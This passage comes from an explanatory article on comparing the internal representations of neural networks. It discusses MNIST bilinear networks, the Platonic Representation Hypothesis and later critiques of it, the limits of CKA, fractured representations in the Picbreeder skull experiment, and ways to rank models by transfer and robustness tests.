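Other common training methods did less to clean up the patterns. Dropout made no visible difference, even when it switched off more than half of the units. Training on shifted or rotated digits made the patterns smoother but left the accidental ones at the edge. Most of the best MNIST models are convolutional, and their layers reuse the same weights across the image, so they are less able to learn something specific to an edge pixel.

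These networks make about 170 to 200 errors, so patterns that explain most of their accuracy may not explain why one convolutional network makes 20 errors and another 25. The method also requires bilinear layers, so it cannot be applied directly to ordinary networks. It can explain individual errors in networks that have these layers. For example, one network misclassified a 2 as a 7 because the straight strokes at the top and down the side matched the main pattern for 7 better than any pattern for 2. Analyzing every discordant image this way would show whether two models fail for different reasons.

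### Whether good models become alike

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and co-workers proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as models improve, their representations become more alike, even across architectures and between image and text models, because they all approach the same statistical model of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but notes that researchers disagree about what the models converge to.

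Other recent work has narrowed the claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger and co-workers, tested how much of the similarity could arise by chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they found that using larger models and combining scores over many layers both inflate similarity. To correct for this, they shuffled the data so that the two models' activations no longer came from the same inputs, then measured the scores again. After the correction, CKA largely stopped rising with model size. Larger models still shared more nearest neighbours, although the distances to those neighbours did not agree in the same way.

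That result does not show that the models' overall structure differs. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that two representations can rank all distances between inputs identically and still have a low CKA, if one stretches large distances more than the other. So there is good evidence that the models place the same inputs close together, but whether their overall structure matches is still open.

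The opposing view is that equal performance can hide a disordered representation. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, with no set goal. Kumar and colleagues then trained a network of the same architecture from new random weights, in the ordinary way, to reproduce the skull.

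The two networks produce practically identical pictures, but their inner layers differ. The bred network represents the skull's left-right symmetry early and reuses it, with separate units for features such as the mouth and eyes. The trained network has irregular patterns and no symmetry until its final layer. Changing single weights in the bred network can alter the width of the mouth or make the skull wink, while such changes in the trained network distort the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call this kind of representation fractured and entangled, because it computes one idea in several disconnected pieces that interfere with one another.

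The experiment proves that two networks can give identical answers to every possible input and still have very different internals. However, this is a position paper, and its evidence is limited to a few pictures. The bred network also had an unusual history, growing step by step under human selection, and the experiment does not show which part of that history made its internals orderly. Nor does it show that disorder harms large models. The paper's GPT-3 example, in which the model added up pencils and pens correctly but not chickens and ducks, rests on three trials of each question.

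Newer work gives this view some support. *Convergence Without Understanding* found that language models' representations agreed most on hard problems, where their reasoning failed, so agreement does not indicate competence. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes a theoretical argument that two representations can be equivalent on all observed data and still respond differently when someone intervenes in the process that produces the data.

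The two views can both be true, because models can resemble one another even if the structure they share is poor. A thousand networks trained in the same way could all converge on the same disordered representation. The small MNIST networks show some of both. The strongest patterns from runs with different seeds had a cosine similarity (a measure of overlap with a maximum of 1) of 0.8 to 0.9, but changing how the networks were trained gave different patterns at equal accuracy.

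### Turning a difference into a ranking

CKA between A and B is the same as between B and A, so it can't show which model is better. It also can't show whether they differ in accuracy. Kornblith and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks with and without batch normalisation had similar representations by CKA, although their accuracies were 93.9% and 91.5%, a difference of 240 test images.

To rank the models, one has to connect the internal difference to an outcome, such as robustness to corruption or transfer, the usefulness of the learned features for a new task. For handwriting, letters from EMNIST are a natural choice for testing transfer. One can freeze both networks, train a linear probe on each network's last hidden layer with the same few labelled letters, and score the probes on thousands of others. Suppose that over ten runs of each recipe, the probes average 71% for A and 74%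 for B, each with a standard deviation of one point. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{(1+1)/10}=0.45$ points, so the gap is more than six standard errors. This is good evidence that B's features are more useful for reading letters, provided that the two layers are about equally wide, since a wider layer gives the probe more features to use.

An internal finding can also suggest a test that works on any model, without access to its weights. The edge patterns in the bilinear networks suggest adding a few specks of ink near the border of every test image, away from the strokes, and counting the new errors. If model A misreads 300 of the speckled digits and model B misreads 30, B is the better choice for reading digits on dirty paper, even if the CKA between them is 0.95.
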